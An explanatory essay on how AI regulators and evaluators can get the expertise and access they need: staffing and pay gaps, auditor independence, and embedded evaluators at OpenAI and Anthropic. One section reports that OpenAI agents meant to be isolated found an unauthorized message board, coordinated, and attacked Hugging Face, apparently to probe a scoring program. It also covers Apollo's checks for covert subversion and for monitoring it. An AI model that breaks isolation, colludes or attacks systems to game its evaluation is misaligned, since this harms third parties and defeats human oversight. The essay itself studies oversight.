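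Fortune (2026) reports that 38 more staff are on the way, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes 40 contract posts in two units. Even if every new recruit joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wrote in Euractiv that he wanted more than 200 across the two units that handle compliance and safety. Both were arguing for strong enforcement, and neither could draw on experience, because no government had supervised frontier developers before.

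The American offices are much smaller. New York's office had no full-time employee until it hired Marc Gilman, a little over three months before the state's law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches at Fordham University (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is well qualified to judge whether a safety framework covers the topics the law requires, but he would probably need someone else to tell him whether a developer's biology test was hard enough.

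Developers can pay far more than any of these offices. Transformer found AI Office vacancies with lightly taxed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. Paying 40 specialists $1 million each would cost $40 million a year, and one think tank put the Office's total funding at about $55 million. An EU recruitment drive in autumn 2026 offered 240 AI specialists a starting salary of €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr.

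The difference in headcount is harder to measure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's estimate that more than 20,000 people are working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The estimate is rough, and most of these people build things that a regulator would only have to review. But even a tenth of them would outnumber the AI Office's safety unit by about 50 to one.

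### Hiring people who know the industry

Some experts accept the lower pay. The AI Office's early recruits included researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's reporting suggests that the Office loses other candidates for reasons mostly unrelated to pay. Hiring takes months, and applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities.

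The UK institute hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and can pay more than usual civil service rates. At least two people left the EU AI Office for the institute in 2025. The EU could therefore narrow the gap somewhat by changing its own hiring rules, even if its pay stayed far below what developers offer.

A regulator can also borrow experts through secondments, in which a university, institute or company lends it an employee for a fixed period, often while continuing to pay her. The regulator gets someone with current knowledge whom it could not afford to hire. But she expects to return to her employer, so if it is a developer, she can't credibly review its reports, and its competitors will object if she reviews theirs.

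Permanent staff also move between developers and the bodies that oversee them. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study of how to implement California's law, lists 18 writers and advisers. Since working on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another writer works at Transluce, a nonprofit that OpenAI has since chosen as an outside evaluator. These moves show how few people understand both the technology and the law, though they are not evidence that the study was biased. A government that seeks independent advice from these people will often get it from someone who may soon work for a company the advice concerns.

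The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for the companies she supervised. This makes the government job less attractive to people who could earn several times as much elsewhere. A regulator could reduce this problem by paying former officials their salaries during the ban. If ten people earning $120,000 left each year and each waited 12 months, this would cost $1.2 million a year. A ban also can't stop officials from being lenient in the hope of a job after it ends.

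### State testing bodies

A government can instead put its scientists in a separate institute that has no power to punish anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's funding. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. Its senior staff have included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

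Developers have less to fear from scientists who cannot fine them. The FAA asked NASA to collect pilots' reports for the same reason. But a developer that gives access voluntarily can choose who gets it. While the AI Office and its outside evaluators were struggling to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, the company offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The offer was useful because ENISA gives the Commission technical support, but it meant that Anthropic had chosen which European officials would examine the model first.

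The UK institute is also limited as a model for other countries because Britain has no frontier AI regulator to act on its results. If the institute's scientists found that a company's safeguards were failing, they could tell the company and the government, but neither would be legally required to act.

New York is trying to connect the testing body to the regulator through the new centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. This could work well when the centre can answer a question from published documents or a released model, such as whether a developer's test of biological knowledge was too easy to be informative. To answer questions about an unreleased model, the centre would still need the developer's cooperation.

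A university is also a less secure place for this work than a government laboratory. Academic researchers rely on publishing, while developers will want secrecy, and the researchers will be testing models from companies where their best students are applying for jobs.

### Who hires and pays the auditor

Illinois will rely on private auditors starting in 2028. They can recruit at market rates and spread the cost of specialists over several clients, so the state does not have to find the experts itself. But the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy.

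The best evidence on how audits change when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, each of which had chosen and paid its own auditor. The researchers moved about half of them, picked at random, to a system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

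Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pollution varies between factories. The worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator, made the largest cuts.

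The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements. It also dealt with chimney emissions, which a technician can measure again, but nobody can remeasure a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. And Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, while very few firms can examine a frontier model.

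Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy. Suppose an auditor makes 50 checks at a developer and gets five wrong, through carelessness or a wish to please the developer. If the state picks ten of the 50 at random and has another team repeat them, it has about a 69% chance of finding at least one error. An auditor who expected these repeats would be more careful with all 50. The state would need access to the same systems and a few people who can tell a wrong result from a reasonable disagreement.

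Paying auditors from a central fund would be simple where developers already pay a fee to the regulator, as they will in Illinois. Examiners would be paid this way under the federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Illinois's law instead lets developers choose their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed who may audit or certify AI, but neither passed that year. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. This would have helped the state exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but would not have changed who pays them. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a reason to seek certification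 even without a legal requirement. They would also have had a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, unless the attorney general withdrew approval from lax ones.

In September's White House accord, six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord sets no common rules for what counts as independent. It also can't remove the limits of the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said this problem is worse for systems of many agents than for a single model, because more things can affect the result. An honest auditor can therefore confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without knowing whether the model is safe.

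### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

No law required OpenAI to let METR and Redwood Research examine the attack on Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from these two organizations' findings.

OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They traced how agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began cooperating. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorized message board, on which METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

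METR also concluded that the agents behind the attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked. Early accounts, including The Next Web's, had said that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. If METR is right, a company that only hid the answers better would leave agents with the same reason to break out.

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate three subjects, according to Mission Local:

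- how effective OpenAI's safeguards against such an incident had been;
- how far its security had failed;
- how well it had investigated the incident and fixed the problems.

The time limit also excluded the weeks after OpenAI first detected irregular activity in May, when its agents were already editing DseWiki. The investigators could not find out what OpenAI's staff noticed in those weeks or what they did about it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had pressed for stricter laws, thought the researchers did a good job but said their report hardly dealt with OpenAI's "organizational failures".

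A regulator would need answers to these excluded questions to decide whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework or reported too late. The investigation produced much better evidence about the agents than about the company. It still provided more information than California's reporting law, under which officials did not require a report on the attack.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so it did not agree to these limits for money. OpenAI controlled the records, and METR could either accept the conditions or learn nothing. An evaluator in this position also has to consider future investigations, because a developer that dislikes its conduct can invite someone else. METR and Redwood disclosed the restrictions, so readers could see which questions remained open, but only a law could have given the two organizations the right to answer them.

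### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives promised "embedded" evaluators, a commitment that goes beyond a single investigation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Unlike someone who receives a finished model for two weeks, such an evaluator could notice that a safety test had disappeared from the schedule, or trace a strange result back to the training that caused it.

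Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture presumably benefits if customers trust Anthropic's models. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

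A separate METR study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research gives a better idea of what deep access can produce. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, along with interviews with employees and test scores for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the estimate.

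The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The public record had evidently misled even specialists, because much of the progress was in models that Anthropic had not released. An official who relied on published model reports would have been misled too.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but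 a much weaker one against showing them to a regulator bound by confidentiality. A law could require developers to send officials the full version of any outside evaluation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

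1. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against the developer.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subverting its developer, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

The evaluators will see unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. These are also among the most important things a regulator would want to learn about from an internal-use risk summary.

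Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI staff say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in March, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

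Mowshowitz thinks the four evaluators are good choices but that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but the agreements give each evaluator the resources its particular assessment needs. Former OpenAI safety researchers have objected to the conditions too. Four months is also short, because an evaluator who leaves in March can't say much about a model that begins training in April.

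Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could have complete access to OpenAI's documents and still miss what its engineers worry about. California's protections for AI whistleblowers cover reports to officials and reports inside the company, but they may not cover reports to an evaluator under contract.

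The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. It has asked experts who should grade the evaluators, how long they should stay, on what grounds a developer may delay publication, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. The NRC faced the question of rotation with its resident inspectors and eventually settled on seven years at a plant, which is longer than some frontier developers have existed.

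### Whether good questions are enough

Another view is that a regulator can manage with much less expertise than these remedies assume if the law makes the developer prove its case. A judge who knows no medicine can still decide a malpractice suit, because each side brings experts and has to answer the other's. Similarly, an official who doesn't know how to build a model could ask its developer what would convince it that the model was dangerous, which test came closest to showing that, and who inside the company disagreed with the decision to release. If the answers were unclear or contradictory, the developer would have failed to prove its case.

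The EU's Model Report already works partly by putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has to justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable. This uses the developer's expertise better than asking forty officials to repeat its work. It also encourages developers to run informative tests, because poor evidence counts against them.

But an official still has to judge the answers. The burden of proof determines who loses when she can't tell whether a claim is true, but it doesn't help her tell. Suppose developers make 20 safety claims in a year and four are wrong. An official who can't distinguish them must accept all 20 if the burden is on her, or reject all 20 if it is on the developers. Rejecting them all stops 16 safe models along with the four dangerous ones, and no government is likely to keep that up for long. With some expertise, she could reject most of the wrong claims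 and few of the correct ones.

At Davis-Besse, the operator already had to prove the plant was safe, but the NRC still waited for proof of danger. Officials who are unsure of their own judgement will probably tend to do the same with AI developers, wherever the statute places the burden of proof.

In a malpractice suit, the patient's lawyer looks for weaknesses in the hospital's evidence, but nobody has that job when a developer files a confidential report. A regulator could pay an outside team to argue against the developer's case. Officials would then only have to judge whether the developer had answered the team's objections, which requires less expertise than finding them. The regulator would have to choose the team, which would need access to the developer's evidence.

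| Who does the checking | Who decides what they can examine | Who receives the findings | Can they order a change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office staff | The Commission, within the limits of the AI Act | The Commission | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, by agreement | The institute and the developer | No |
| Illinois's auditors, from 2028 | State law and the audit contract | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | No |
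| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer, then the public after any redactions | No |

Embedded evaluators have probably learned more about frontier developers than any regulator has, but they can see only what the developer allows. The AI Office has strong powers but too few people to use them. The most promising approach is therefore for the regulator to use its legal powers on behalf of outside evaluators by choosing them, setting their questions and receiving their results without redactions. The AI Office could already do much of this under its power to appoint experts for evaluations. In Illinois, the legislature would have to take the choice of auditor away from the developers.

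Even with these remedies, a regulator needs experts on its own staff, and if a government has to put one remedy first, it should be hiring them. Officials who can't recognize a bad evaluation will hire the wrong evaluators, ask for the wrong tests and accept weak answers.

Cost need not be an obstacle where developers pay the regulator's expenses. Assigning each of five developers a team of 15, the size of the Fed's team at Silicon Valley Bank, would take 75 people. At $200,000 per person, they would cost $15 million a year, or $3 million per developer, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above New York's $500 million threshold. Even at $1 million per person, the bill would be 3% of that company's revenue and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Finding 75 qualified people willing to take the job would be harder, and several states and the EU would also be looking for them.
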